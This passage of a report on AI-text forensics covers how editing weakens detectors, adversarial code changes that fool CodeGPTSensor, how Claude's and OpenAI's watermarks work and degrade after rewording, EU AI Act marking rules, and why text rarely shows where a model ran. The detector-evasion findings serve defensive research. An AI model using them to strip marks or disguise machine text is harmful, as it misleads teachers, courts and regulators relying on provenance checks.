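Some of these errors may depend on what counts as AI text. Each chatbot estimated the share of the prose that came from AI, and the researchers counted 0.5 or more as a verdict of "AI". A chatbot that correctly estimated that a model had changed 2% of an essay would therefore be marked wrong. The chatbots did better at identifying whose ideas the texts contained. The closed-weight models credited the ideas to a person 96–99% of the time, so they could often separate a person's argument from a model's wording.

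A document's date shows at most when someone wrote the first draft, since a model can edit a 2015 report in 2026. On human texts that a model had edited, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy on the prose fell from 80% to 35% when it cited an early date as proof of human authorship.

Light AI editing is not easy to detect, whatever rule an institution sets. Of the texts in which a model had only corrected the grammar, EditLens labelled 42% as human. That would suit a school that allows spell-checkers but forbids ghostwriting, and so needs a threshold for how much AI editing to accept, but not a competition that forbids all AI help.

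### A person edits a model's draft

Editing a model's draft can remove much of what detectors look for. In *Beemo*, Artemova, Lucas and colleagues (2024) collected 2,187 responses from ten open-weight models to requests such as summarising a passage or answering a question. Twenty-five experienced editors checked the facts and improved the style, and two other models separately edited the same responses. The table gives each detector's AUROC for telling the results from human answers to the same requests. MAGE is a trained detector, and the others score how predictable the text is.

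| Detector | Unedited machine text | Edited by a person | Edited by Llama 3.1 70B | Edited by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Log-probability under Qwen2-7B | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| DetectGPT with Qwen2-7B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| MAGE | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

After expert editing, the detector Binoculars was not much better than guessing. The human editors had a larger effect than the models, and the amount of editing does not explain the difference. By one measure, the editors changed an average of 70% of each text, GPT-4o changed 60% and Llama changed 80%. A more likely reason is that people choose words that are harder for a model to predict, while a model replaces predictable words with other predictable words.

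The texts were often short and came from models released in 2023 and 2024. Artemova and colleagues did not test any commercial detectors. Thai and colleagues later ran EditLens on the same collection. The editors' changes lowered the EditLens score for 89% of the responses, by an average of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied 81 ordinary writers on tasks where personal style matters, such as wedding vows, eulogies and letters of apology. Each person wrote some texts alone. For others, they supplied a few details, received a draft of about 150 words from OpenAI's o4-mini, and revised it to sound like themselves.

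The researchers compared the texts using a neural network trained to recognise authors by style. Revision moved the drafts about half a standard deviation towards the person's own writing and lowered their Pangram scores by a similar amount. But the revised texts were still much closer in style to the model's writing, and closer to other people's revised texts, than to the same person's unassisted writing. People's additions were individual, but they left in place features that all the drafts shared.

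The writers did not notice this, and rated their revised texts as just as true to their style as the ones they had written alone. Someone who says "this sounds like me" about a revised draft may be sincere, and a detector that flags it may still be picking up a real trace of the model. The study may exaggerate how far the revised texts were from the writers' own style, because the texts they wrote alone were for different tasks. Baumler and colleagues also asked people to invent the details, so nobody was writing to a real spouse or a grieving friend.

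A machine draft that a writer has revised contains some of the writer's own habits, so it may resemble their older work more than an unedited draft would. A partial match in the comparison suggested earlier is therefore weaker evidence that the person wrote the text alone than it first appears.

Editing by a model raises the EditLens score of a human text, and editing by a person lowers the score of a machine text, so an intermediate score can come from either kind of editing. *MixDetect* (2026) scores each word, then separates how much of a text a model edited from how heavily it edited those parts. Light changes to 90% of a text and heavy changes to 20% of it can produce the same total score. The total agrees closely with EditLens (rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.94) and barely changes when one person edits another's text. But like the EditLens score, it falls when a person edits a machine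 draft, so the total alone cannot show whether a person or a model wrote the first draft.

*Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) presents RACE, a method that uses the connections between parts of an argument to identify a text's creator and the style of individual clauses to identify its editor. The idea is that editing changes wording more than structure. RACE outperformed 12 other methods at sorting texts into four types. It would probably be less reliable when an editor reorganises the argument, because the structure would then no longer come only from the creator.

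### A second model rewrites the text

When one model rewrites another's text, the result is still machine-written, and detectors usually still classify it that way. In *Beemo*, editing by Llama or GPT-4o lowered Binoculars' AUROC by 0.04 to 0.06, compared with 0.23 for editing by people. The loss from model editing is small, especially since the model-edited versions averaged only about 100 tokens, less than half the length of the originals, and short texts are harder to classify.

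EditLens also responds to a model's edits mainly when a human wrote the original. When Thai and colleagues had models edit 412 machine-written texts, the average score fell by 0.05, whereas a single edit of a human-written text raised the average by 0.38. If EditLens measured editing of any kind, it would have reacted to both.

The losses can be larger when a tool rewrites text specifically to avoid detection, as in the tests of humanizers described earlier. A detector's performance on ordinary chatbot rewriting is therefore a poor guide to its performance on these tools' output. Rewriting also replaces some of the words that a watermark depends on.

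Rewriting makes it less clear which model wrote a text. Sun and colleagues' classifier usually still identified the first model after another had rephrased its replies, but they did not test whether it could identify the second. If GPT rewrites a Claude draft, an examiner who names only one lab is partly right but leaves out the other model's contribution. A text that passed through three or four models would be even harder to describe.

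### Edited code

Code has the same mixture of histories. Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Droid*, built a collection of more than a million samples in seven programming languages, using 43 models, and divided it into four classes:

- human code;
- machine code;
- refined code, in which a model continued a person's program, filled a gap in it or rewrote it;
- adversarial code, from models that the researchers had prompted or trained to write like human programmers.

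For the continuations, the model received between 10% and 85% of a program's lines and wrote the rest. All of these count as refined, so the label covers both programs written mostly by a person and programs written mostly by the model.

The researchers trained a detector, DroidDetect, on this collection. Its best version had a weighted F1 (the average across classes, weighted by their size) of 0.99 when separating human from machine code, and 0.94 with all four classes. A much smaller detector by Batra, Thukral and colleagues, in *Scalable and Interpretable Authorship Attribution for AI Generated Code*, reached 0.91 on the four classes with 5 million parameters, using the frequencies and order of tokens and surface style. Detecting most of the signal in this collection therefore does not require a large network.

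Detectors that had not trained on such code did much worse. The table's first column of figures gives the share of human code each detector recognised as human, and the second gives the share of adversarial code it detected.

| Detector | Human code recognised | Adversarial code caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 53% | 10% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 84% | 48% |
| M4, trained on prose | 40% | 73% |
| M4, retrained on *Droid* | 91% | 67% |
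| DroidDetect, large version | 98% | 92% |

M4 also flagged 60% of the human code, which makes its 73% less impressive. DroidDetect had the advantage of training on adversarial samples made in the same way as the test samples, so its high scores may not carry over to other collections. ModernBERT, the network DroidDetect is based on, did much worse on the similar four-label task in *AICD Bench*, though that test used a different kind of average.

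In *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much small changes to code weaken detection. They used a program to alter Java and Python functions without changing what the functions do, and tested CodeGPTSensor, a detector trained on human and ChatGPT code, on the original and altered versions.

| Test code | Original detector | Retrained detector |
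|---|---|---|
| Java, unaltered | 96.7% | 97.0% |
| Java, altered | 32.5% | 94.4% |
| Python, unaltered | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Python, altered | 26.0% | 96.9% |

The original detector's accuracy on altered code was well below the 50% expected from guessing because the program searched for the changes most likely to fool a detector. People who tidy up a chatbot's code for their own use don't do this, so the table shows something close to a worst case. Changes not aimed at a detector can lower accuracy far less. For example, the shortened names in Tihanyi and colleagues' JavaScript programs barely lowered it.

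The detector's confidence scores did not reveal its mistakes. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, it classified a function as machine-written with 99.99% confidence. After a trivial change, it classified the function as human-written with 99.95% confidence.

Retraining on altered examples restored nearly all of the lost accuracy without reducing accuracy on ordinary code. But the test used the same altered programs for both versions of the detector, and a new search aimed at the retrained version might find other weaknesses.

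## Watermarks as evidence of the provider

A watermark is a pattern that the company running a model deliberately puts into the model's word choices, whereas stylometry looks for unplanned habits. Testing for a watermark requires the secret key but no samples of the model's writing, and it does not matter whether the text sounds like a machine. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) draws the same contrast with detectors such as Pangram, which lack the key and look for telltale phrasing instead.

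A watermark key can also distinguish models when style can't. Chatbots mistook most of Kimi K3's texts for Claude's, but Kimi K3's words should match Claude's key only as often as expected by chance. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, before Anthropic began watermarking text, so it can't have picked up the watermark from Claude's outputs along with the style.

### How the mark gets into the text

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. According to Every's *Claude’s Text Watermark, Explained* (2026), Google has marked Gemini's text in this way since the same year. The underlying idea goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. SynthID-Text keeps the model's probabilities for the next token and changes only the source of the randomness in the draw. In a simplified version, the software does the following for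 each token:

1. It draws two candidates from the model's probabilities instead of one.
2. It puts the secret key, the last few tokens and each candidate through a formula that returns 0 or 1. The result looks random to anyone without the key, but the same inputs always give the same result.
3. If one candidate has a 1 and the other a 0, it picks the one with the 1. If they tie, it picks either at random.

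The full method draws more candidates and runs a knockout tournament with a new set of 0s and 1s in each round, so every token provides more evidence.

The marked text contains more 1s than chance would produce, but no word becomes more likely on average across contexts. "Overcast" may be chosen over "grey" after one phrase but not after another. Suppose a word has probability p. Both candidates are that word with probability p², and exactly one of them is with probability 2p(1 − p). In the second case the word is chosen half the time, averaged over all contexts, so its total probability is p² + p(1 − p) = p, the same as without the mark. By contrast, the green-list scheme described earlier raises the probabilities of favoured words, so it changes what the model tends to write.

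Google DeepMind also tested the effect on readers by watermarking part of Gemini's traffic. Anthropic reports that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference.

### Ten word choices

Suppose a model writes: "The weather on Sunday was cold and grey. We almost stayed home, but Anna wanted to hike to the lake, so we packed some soup and left early." The table shows ten points where the model could plausibly have continued in more than one way. The candidates and their values are invented.

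| Text just before the choice | First candidate | Second candidate | Word chosen | Its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold and | overcast (0) | grey (1) | grey | 1 |
| We | almost (1) | nearly (0) | almost | 1 |
| almost stayed | home (1) | inside (1) | home | 1 |
| but Anna | hoped (0) | wanted (1) | wanted | 1 |
| wanted to | hike (0) | walk (0) | hike | 0 |
| to the | lake (1) | river (0) | lake | 1 |
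| so we | packed (1) | took (1) | packed | 1 |
| packed some | bread (0) | soup (1) | soup | 1 |
| soup and | left (0) | went (0) | left | 0 |
| and left | early (1) | quickly (1) | early | 1 |

An examiner can later recompute the last column from only the two sentences and the key. For each word, the examiner runs the formula again on the key and the preceding words. This does not require the model or the losing candidates.

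Eight of the ten words have a 1. In unmarked text each word has an even chance of a 1, so the average would be five, and about 5% of unmarked texts would score eight or more. In marked text the chance of a 1 is three in four when the candidates differ, because the word gets a 0 only if both candidates have a 0. Each 1 is therefore 1.5 times as likely in marked text as in unmarked text, and each 0 is half as likely. The likelihood ratio is 1.5⁸ × 0.5² = 6.4, which is weak evidence of a watermark. If a longer text had 100 such choices and 75 of the chosen words had a 1, the ratio would be about 480,000, and only about one in 3.5 million unmarked texts would score that high.

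A watermark has a clear advantage over a trained detector because its 0s and 1s depend on the key. Someone who writes formal English or English as a second language is therefore no more likely to match the watermark than anyone else. The provider can also calculate the false-positive rate, at least roughly, without collecting human texts that resemble the disputed one. This calculation assumes that the detector counts a repeated phrase only once, because a word always gets the same value when it follows the same words.

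### Facts, proofreading and code

The mark needs places where more than one word would do. Anthropic's example is a sentence that begins "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". The next word has to be "Mathematica", so both candidates will almost always be the same word, and whether it has a 1 is pure chance. If c is the probability that the two candidates are the same, the chance of a 1 is

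1/2 + (1 − c)/4

For "So long and thanks for", with the four probabilities given earlier, c is 0.33 and the chance of a 1 is 0.67. For a word with a probability of 0.99, the chance of a 1 is 0.505, hardly different from the chance in unmarked text.

An examiner who has only the text and the key can't tell which words the model chose freely, so the test counts the forced ones too. In an unmarked 200-word passage, about 100 words would have a 1, give or take seven. If the model had a free choice at 100 places, the marked version would average 125. With only 20 free choices it would average 105, well within the normal range for unmarked text. Free choices can be few, and Every's explainer finds only eight places in a 55-word paragraph where a similar word would have worked.

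Proofreading leaves little trace for the same reason. If Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, only the corrections can carry the mark. Style-based detectors also perform poorly on lightly edited text. A translation by Claude carries the full mark, though, because Claude chooses every word.

Code contains less of the watermark than most prose because a wrong token can break a program. Comments leave more room to choose between words, and Anthropic says the watermark can appear there. Comments were also among the best stylistic clues to which model wrote a program, so deleting them removes much of both kinds of evidence.

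### How often OpenAI's detector finds its mark

OpenAI's own watermark, textGrain, also puts a statistical signal into word choices. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports the company's test results. With a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector recognised about 80% of marked 200-token passages about psychology and about 95% of those twice as long. The rates were "substantially lower" on mathematics. OpenAI also says that textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but gives no figures for that comparison.

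Once a quarter of the words had changed, detection fell to 17%. A drop of that size is plausible for any mark that depends on the preceding words. If each word's value depends on that word and the four before it, and someone replaces a quarter of the words at random, all five survive with a probability of 0.75⁵, or 24%, so about three quarters of the evidence is lost. Cutting whole paragraphs does much less harm, because most of the remaining words still follow the same words as before.

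These figures give likelihood ratios. For an unedited 200-token passage on psychology, finding the mark favours marked OpenAI text over unmarked text by 80 to 1, and not finding it favours unmarked text by about 5 to 1. For a passage with a quarter of its words changed, finding the mark still favours marked OpenAI text by 17 to 1, but not finding it favours unmarked text by only 1.2 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

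A 1% false-positive rate would also be too high for screening school essays, for the same reason as with other detectors. The provider can set a stricter cut-off, which reduces recall a little on long passages and a lot on short ones.

### What EU law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has required companies that offer generative AI systems in the EU to mark the output in a form that software can read, and to make the marks detectable. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts, gives the details. Signing the Code is voluntary, but according to the Commission, companies that do not sign still have to show that their own measures are adequate.

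For images and other files, the Code normally requires signed metadata as well as a watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. The Code exempts "very short text" and requires a mark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reads this as exempting all text under 200 tokens. Many emails, comments and product reviews would be exempt under that reading.

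The European Commission (2026) published guidelines in July that narrow the duty further. They exclude source code, and this exclusion may cover comments that form an integral part of it. They also exempt spelling and grammar corrections, minor polishing and translations, but not summaries or rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning. Anthropic marks more than the guidelines require, since its watermark applies to any word that Claude chooses. A student who uses AI for homework has no duty under the Act to disclose it, but the chatbot's provider still has to mark the text.

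Providers may add what the Code calls forensic detection, which recognises a system's output after someone has stripped the mark. The Code's drafters judged in June 2026 that these methods were not mature enough to satisfy the law. Pangram separates human from machine prose well, but a provider would have to recognise its own output in particular. Style alone can identify the output of the three largest US labs fairly well, but it works poorly for most others.

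### Who marks text, and who can check it

All Claude models released since 2 August 2026 carry the watermark, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. It applies worldwide because Anthropic does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region. It also applies when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic has since added the mark to older models, going back to Claude Opus 3. The mark may be unreliable on six of these older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, if the user changes the temperature or two related sampling settings.

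OpenAI has taken a narrower approach. It announced in October 2026 that it would mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text for users in the EU over the following weeks. Elsewhere the mark is off by default. Developers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) can turn it on for some models in any country, but it is off by default there too. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations".

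Neither company lets the general public check text for watermarks. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups in the EU, as well as selected businesses that need to check their own Claude output. OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations and decides case by case. Its detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI mark, and does not identify the user or reveal any prompts. Both companies offer free public checkers, but these do not cover watermarks in text. A teacher with a suspicious essay would have to go through an institution with access and would need a separate check for each provider.

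The Code permits these restrictions for plain text, on the grounds that the results may be unreliable or misleading, but only until better detectors exist. This is in some tension with the Commission's guidelines, which require providers to make a means of detection available to people who may be exposed to the content. Providers also have a reason to keep the key itself secret, because anyone who had it could write text that passes as marked, or edit a marked text until the signal disappeared. Public access to the detector carries some of the same risk, since a person could keep changing a text and retesting it.

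Systems on the EU market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Since then the law has applied to both old and new systems, so providers have a harder time excusing unmarked text of ordinary length from a covered service. But the deadline did not add marks to text generated earlier or give everyone access to the detectors. In *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule*, Byrne (2026) reported on the day of the deadline that Aaronson, who used to work at OpenAI, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" at the lack of effective public tools.

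Checking should become easier in 2027, because signatories have to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February, for example through a shared service or a public signal that directs people to the right detector. The Code also entitles users to download a signed result with a timestamp and a digital fingerprint of the text they submitted. A court or journal could use this result to confirm that the provider tested exactly the disputed text.

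### What the Code asks of open-weight developers

Article 50 applies to AI systems, such as chatbots, even if they are open source, but not to a model that a developer releases by itself for others to build on. A company that puts an open-weight model into a chatbot for EU users therefore has to mark the chatbot's text, while the lab that published the weights does not. The Code encourages model developers to build in a watermark and provide a detector, but doesn't require either. For open-source releases, it is enough to advise users in the documentation not to remove metadata marks.

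According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), the December 2025 draft of the Code suggested that open-weight models should carry marks encoded in the weights during training. The final Code contains no such measure.

SynthID-Text adds its watermark in the software that picks the tokens. Someone who downloads a model also chooses that software, and can use a version without a watermark. A watermark in the weights would come with the download, although further training might weaken it. OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source, which would make it easier for others to mark their text but would not require them to.

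Many developers of open-weight models have not joined the Code either. The European Commission's (2026) list of signatories, updated on 18 November, includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the providers, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Zhipu. The closed-weight developer xAI is missing too. The missing companies still have to comply with Article 50 for any systems they offer in the EU, so their absence doesn't prove that their text is unmarked.

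### What a mark shows when it is there

A watermark detected by a strict test is strong evidence that a particular provider's model produced at least some of the words. For a long, unedited passage, it is better evidence of the provider than any comparison of style.

A watermark does not show who wrote a text in the ordinary sense. Anthropic says its mark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. If a novelist has Claude translate a chapter from Polish, the English text will be fully marked, even though the novelist invented every scene. An article written by a person may also test positive if it quotes several paragraphs from ChatGPT. The mark contains nothing that identifies the user.

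The mark is also evidence of which company developed the model, but another company's servers may have run it. Claude's text carries the same kind of mark whether the request went to Anthropic or to one of its cloud partners.

### What a missing mark leaves open

A negative result from a watermark detector rules out very little. The text may be human, or it may come from a model whose provider doesn't mark text or whose key the examiner hasn't tried. It could be Claude text from 2025, a ChatGPT answer written in Brazil, an API response with the watermark off, a 100-word email, or a marked draft that somebody reworded. To judge whether a machine wrote the text, the examiner still has to use stylistic methods, which are error-prone.

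A missing mark also doesn't show that the writer ran a model locally, because all the machine-written examples just listed can come from a provider's servers. A locally run model will usually leave no mark, so finding none does slightly favour local use. Suppose an examiner could run every provider's detector, and together they found a mark in 40% of all hosted text. The other 60% would look like unmarked local text, so the likelihood ratio in favour of local use would be 1 divided by 0.6, or about 1.7. The ratio would be closer to 1 if the text was short or edited.

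## Why the text does not show where the model ran

Suppose a hospital learns that an open-weight model drafted a discharge summary. Staff are allowed to run that model on the hospital's own server, but not to send patient data to an outside company that offers the same model. The model writes the same kind of text in both places, so even a more accurate detector would not show which one the staff used.

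### The same probabilities everywhere

The argument that location leaves no trace has four steps:

1. The weights and the text so far, including any system prompt, fix the probability of every possible next token.
2. Settings such as temperature fix how the software adjusts those probabilities before it draws a token.
3. The probability of the whole text is the product of the adjusted probabilities of its tokens.
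4. The location of the computer appears nowhere in this calculation. If a laptop and a data centre use the same weights, input and settings, every factor in the product is the same.

The likelihood ratio between the two locations is therefore

P(text | model, input, settings, local) / P(text | model, input, settings, hosted) = 1

In the earlier example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the token after "So long and thanks for", whether it runs on a laptop or in a data centre. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and multiplying 500 such ratios for a 500-token text still gives 1. Different computers round the numbers slightly differently, but measuring that requires access to the system itself.

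The total variation distance between the two sources is zero, so AUROC can't exceed 0.5, the same as guessing, however many texts the examiner has.

Models keep their habits when other companies run them. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a way to identify a model from its one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a color". Each model has a few odd answers that it repeats, such as "petrichor" where most models answer "lavender". The researchers checked 96 endpoints, the addresses at which companies offer models, and 92 matched the advertised model. Of the other four, one served a different model, one probably had different reasoning settings, and two remain unexplained. An examiner who has only a finished text can't question the model, but the result still supports the claim that models keep their habits.

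### From the model to the location

An examiner seldom knows the model for certain, so the text can still be indirect evidence of where it ran. If the style points to a model that people mostly run at home, local use becomes more likely. The calculation covers every candidate model:

P(local | text) = P(model 1 | text) × P(local | model 1) + P(model 2 | text) × P(local | model 2) + …

Reading the text changes only the first factor in each product. The second factor, the share of a model's use that is local, depends on what hardware people own and which services they pay for.

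Suppose an examiner studies an essay and decides that there is a 70% chance that it came from a closed-weight model available only on its developer's servers, and a 30% chance that it came from a particular open-weight model. Suppose also that 40% of that open-weight model's use is local. The chance that the model ran locally is

0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12

An examiner who took "open-weight" to mean "local" would have said 30%. The next table shows the effect of a longer sample or a better detector.

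| Conclusion from the style | Closed-weight model | Open-weight model | Chance of local use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 70% | 30% | 12% |
| Longer sample, closer to the open-weight model | 5% | 95% | 38% |
| Certainly the open-weight model | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| Certainly the closed-weight model | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Better evidence of style can move the answer anywhere from 0% to 40%, but only a fact from outside the text can raise it above 40%. The 40% rises to nearly 100% if the writer's employer runs the open-weight model on its own server and blocks all outside services, and falls to nearly zero if the writer owns only an old phone. Such facts also change the 70/30 split, since someone who can't reach outside services is unlikely to have used the closed-weight model.

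For a real model, the figure corresponding to the 40% would be hard to find, because hosting services' traffic counts leave out what people run on their own machines. It also differs between models, since a model that fits on a laptop will have more local users than one that needs a rack of servers.

### Size, precision and settings

The argument so far holds the model, input and settings fixed, but local and hosted users don't choose them in the same way, which is the best reason to expect a text to carry some trace of where the model ran. *HARISSA* (2026) reports that laptops and phones run only small models, currently with a few billion parameters, and that these give wrong answers mainly to complex questions. *As We May Search* (2026) also calls small models the only viable option on a laptop, and notes that one with 7 billion parameters takes up less than 5 GB once quantised. Expensive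 laptops can run larger models, as Migdał's MacBook did with 27 billion parameters, but laptops generally run small ones. People who run models at home can also choose unusual temperatures and leave out the long system prompts of commercial chatbots.

The examiner could replace the 40% with the local share of that model's quantised use, which may well be higher, but only if they can tell from the text that the model was quantised.

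### Looking for quantisation in the text

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* for customers who suspect that a hosting company has quietly replaced the model they pay for with a cheaper version. They ran four open-weight models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, each in its original form and in two quantised forms, FP8 and INT8, which store every parameter in 8 bits. All the versions answered prompts from the same collection of chats at a temperature of 0.6.

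For each version, the researchers collected 10,000 answers for training and 1,000 for testing. They trained classifiers to tell the original's answers from a quantised version's, using BERT, T5, GPT-2 and LLM2Vec as pretrained encoders (networks that turn a text into a list of numbers). The two labels were equally common, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the four encoders.

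| Model | Original against FP8 | Original against INT8 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 49.9–50.6% | 49.9–51.6% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 49.8–51.2% | 49.0–51.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 48.7–50.6% | 49.7–51.2% |
| Qwen2, 72 billion | 48.8–50.3% | 49.5–50.8% |

The 32 results average 50.15%. A classifier that guessed on 2,000 test answers would score between about 47.8% and 52.2% in 95% of tests, and every result falls in that range. The method itself works, since Cai and colleagues note that the same setup had been about 98% accurate at telling different models apart and about 80% accurate at telling a larger model from a smaller one in the same series.

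Quantisation rounds each weight, which shifts the next-token probabilities so slightly that a single text contains little evidence of it. Suppose it lowers "all" from 0.44 to 0.43 and raises "the" from 0.33 to 0.34. If the original model wrote the text, each token drawn at that point multiplies the likelihood ratio for the original by about 1.0003 on average. After 500 such tokens the ratio is typically 1.14, which is hardly any evidence. The examiner would also need the prompt and both versions of the model to calculate it. With 1,000 answers of that length the evidence would be overwhelming, so an auditor who can question the system for hours is in a much better position.

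People often compress models to fewer than 8 bits to fit them on a home computer. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) tested four open-weight models on 3,000 questions at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The researchers fed the answers to the 16-bit version of the model that wrote them and trained a simple classifier on its activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads. The classifier identified the right precision just under 40% of the time, against 33% for guessing. For Gemma 3, the best classifier recognised 48% of the 4-bit answers, 37% of the 16-bit ones and 30% of the 8-bit ones.

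Izawa and colleagues then trained the models themselves to judge precision, using thousands of questions and dropping any that all three versions had answered in identical words. Training raised the models' accuracy on single texts from 33% to about 38%. When shown all three versions' answers to one question, they picked out the 4-bit answer more than 85% of the time, but they still confused the 8-bit and 16-bit answers. An examiner could set up a similar comparison only after finding out the model and the exact prompt.

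A classifier that read the model's activations while each version processed the same prompt could tell the versions apart with almost 100% accuracy in the early and middle layers. But the software uses the model's output probabilities to draw a single token at each step, and almost none of that information reaches the text. Asking the model doesn't help either, because before special training the models could not reliably report whether they were quantised.

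### Hosts quantise too

Even a perfect test for quantisation would be weak evidence of local use, because hosting companies also quantise models to cut their costs. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 hosted endpoints for one open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and six ran 8-bit or "Turbo" versions. If every local copy were quantised, a positive result would be about three times as likely from a local copy as from a hosted one (19 to 6). This ratio counts each endpoint equally, however much text it produces. With the existing tests for single texts, the ratio would be very close to 1.

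Comparing many outputs with a full-precision reference distinguished the six endpoints from the rest. The six also scored 5.5 and 9 points lower than the reference on two sets of mathematics problems. But mistakes in a single text are a poor clue to whether the model was quantised. In Cai and colleagues' tests, the smallest Llama solved about 20% of one set of hard problems in its original form and 15% after quantisation, so the quantised version was only 1.07 times as likely to give a wrong answer. The 70-billion-parameter version did equally well in both forms.

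### Hosted small models and local large ones

A model's size is easier to detect than its precision, so it makes a slightly better clue. Suppose that half of the local use of some series involves its smallest model, compared with a tenth of the hosted use. Knowing for certain that the smallest model wrote a text would then favour local use by 5 to 1. But a classifier that is right 80% of the time would answer "small" for 50% of local texts and 26% of hosted ones:

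- local: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50
- hosted: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

The ratio drops to 1.9. That is about as weak as the evidence from a missing watermark.

The shares in this example may also be too favourable to the idea. Hosts also sell small models, because they are cheap and fast. *As We May Search* compared local models with gpt-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller hosted models. The best of four local models gave an answer containing the right fact 56% of the time, against 60% for gpt-4o-mini, a difference of about six of the 147 questions. At those rates, a wrong fact would be only 1.1 times as likely from the local model.

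Some local users run very large models. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) ran the open-weight models Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 on a single Mac Studio, a desktop computer, with 512 GB of memory. The models took up roughly 200 to 400 GB when stored at 3 or 4 bits per parameter. The researchers could have sent the same prompts to the same models through a hosting company.

Hosts also offer unusual settings. In a March 2025 survey of providers, Cai and colleagues listed six that served open-weight models with full control over temperature and similar settings, including Together.ai, Hugging Face and Amazon's cloud service Bedrock. Temperature is hard to recover from a text anyway, as Sun and colleagues found when they tried to tell five settings apart. A missing system prompt may be easier to notice, since ChatGPT's long prompt changed GPT-3.5's style considerably. But developers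 who call a hosted model directly can also leave the prompt out, so its absence would suggest that the text didn't come from a chatbot app but wouldn't show whether the model ran locally or on a host.

The subject of a text can be a better hint than its style about where the model ran. A summary full of patient details might suggest that the writer avoided outside services, because European law restricts the transfer of health data. But *HARISSA* also points out that hospitals can send such records to a hosted model under a suitable contract. Either way, the examiner would be relying on knowledge of hospitals and their rules, and the same details in a text written by a person would suggest just as much about them.

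### Closed weights, therefore hosted

Inferring where the model ran is more promising when its weights are closed. Unless someone has stolen the weights, the text must come from a system that the developer or a partner runs, which is why the worked example has 0%. This inference can be wrong, because the model may have been misidentified, another model may have worked on the text, or the developer may have installed the model in a customer's building.

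The most common problem is that the text is attributed to the wrong model. The strongest chatbots mistake nearly all texts by the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 for Claude's, and most texts by the newest Qwen and MiniMax models for GPT's. Desai and colleagues cite a US advisory saying that Alibaba and MiniMax distilled GPT-5. Some of these models may be too large for home use, but Qwen3.8 27B has the same number of parameters as the earlier Qwen model that Migdał ran on a MacBook. A writer could therefore produce an essay on a laptop with no internet connection, and a leading detector would probably attribute it to OpenAI.

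How often this misleads an examiner depends on who is writing. Suppose a magazine receives 300 stories by Claude and 50 by open-weight models that read like Claude, and that 40% of the 50 were generated locally. A chatbot attributes 99% of the Claude stories and 89% of the others to Anthropic, or about 342 stories. About 18 of these, or 5%, were generated locally, so "hosted" is usually the right conclusion. On a forum for people who run their own models, the numbers might be reversed, with 50 texts by Claude and 300 by the others. At the same rates, about 107 of the 317 texts attributed to Anthropic, or 34%, would have been generated locally. If the examiner can have a text tested for Claude's watermark, a positive result would remove most of this doubt.

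Texts that pass through two models cause a different problem. Suppose a nurse asks Claude for a blank discharge summary, then has a model on the hospital's server fill in the patient's details and rephrase the whole text. A classifier like the one Sun and colleagues built would probably still name Claude, because theirs usually recognised the first model even after another had rephrased its text. The hospital might then wrongly conclude that patient data had gone to an outside service, when only its own server had handled the data.

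If the nurse instead drafted with the local model and sent the result to Claude for polishing, the same classifier might well attribute the text to the local model, even though the patient's details went to an outside service. The models behind such a text ran in two places, and identifying them both would not show which of them received the patient's details.

### Closed models in customers' buildings

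Some companies sell closed models for use on customers' premises, as Google does with Gemini. According to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025), the version for systems with no outside connection became generally available in August 2025. Sambi (2026) says in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* that this version runs on hardware supplied by Google, while the connected version runs on the customer's own. But Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* describes the connected version's hardware as managed by Google, so it is unclear how much control customers have over it. The chief executive of Samsung SDS, a Korean company, says the company uses Gemini on its premises to predict when factory equipment will need maintenance.

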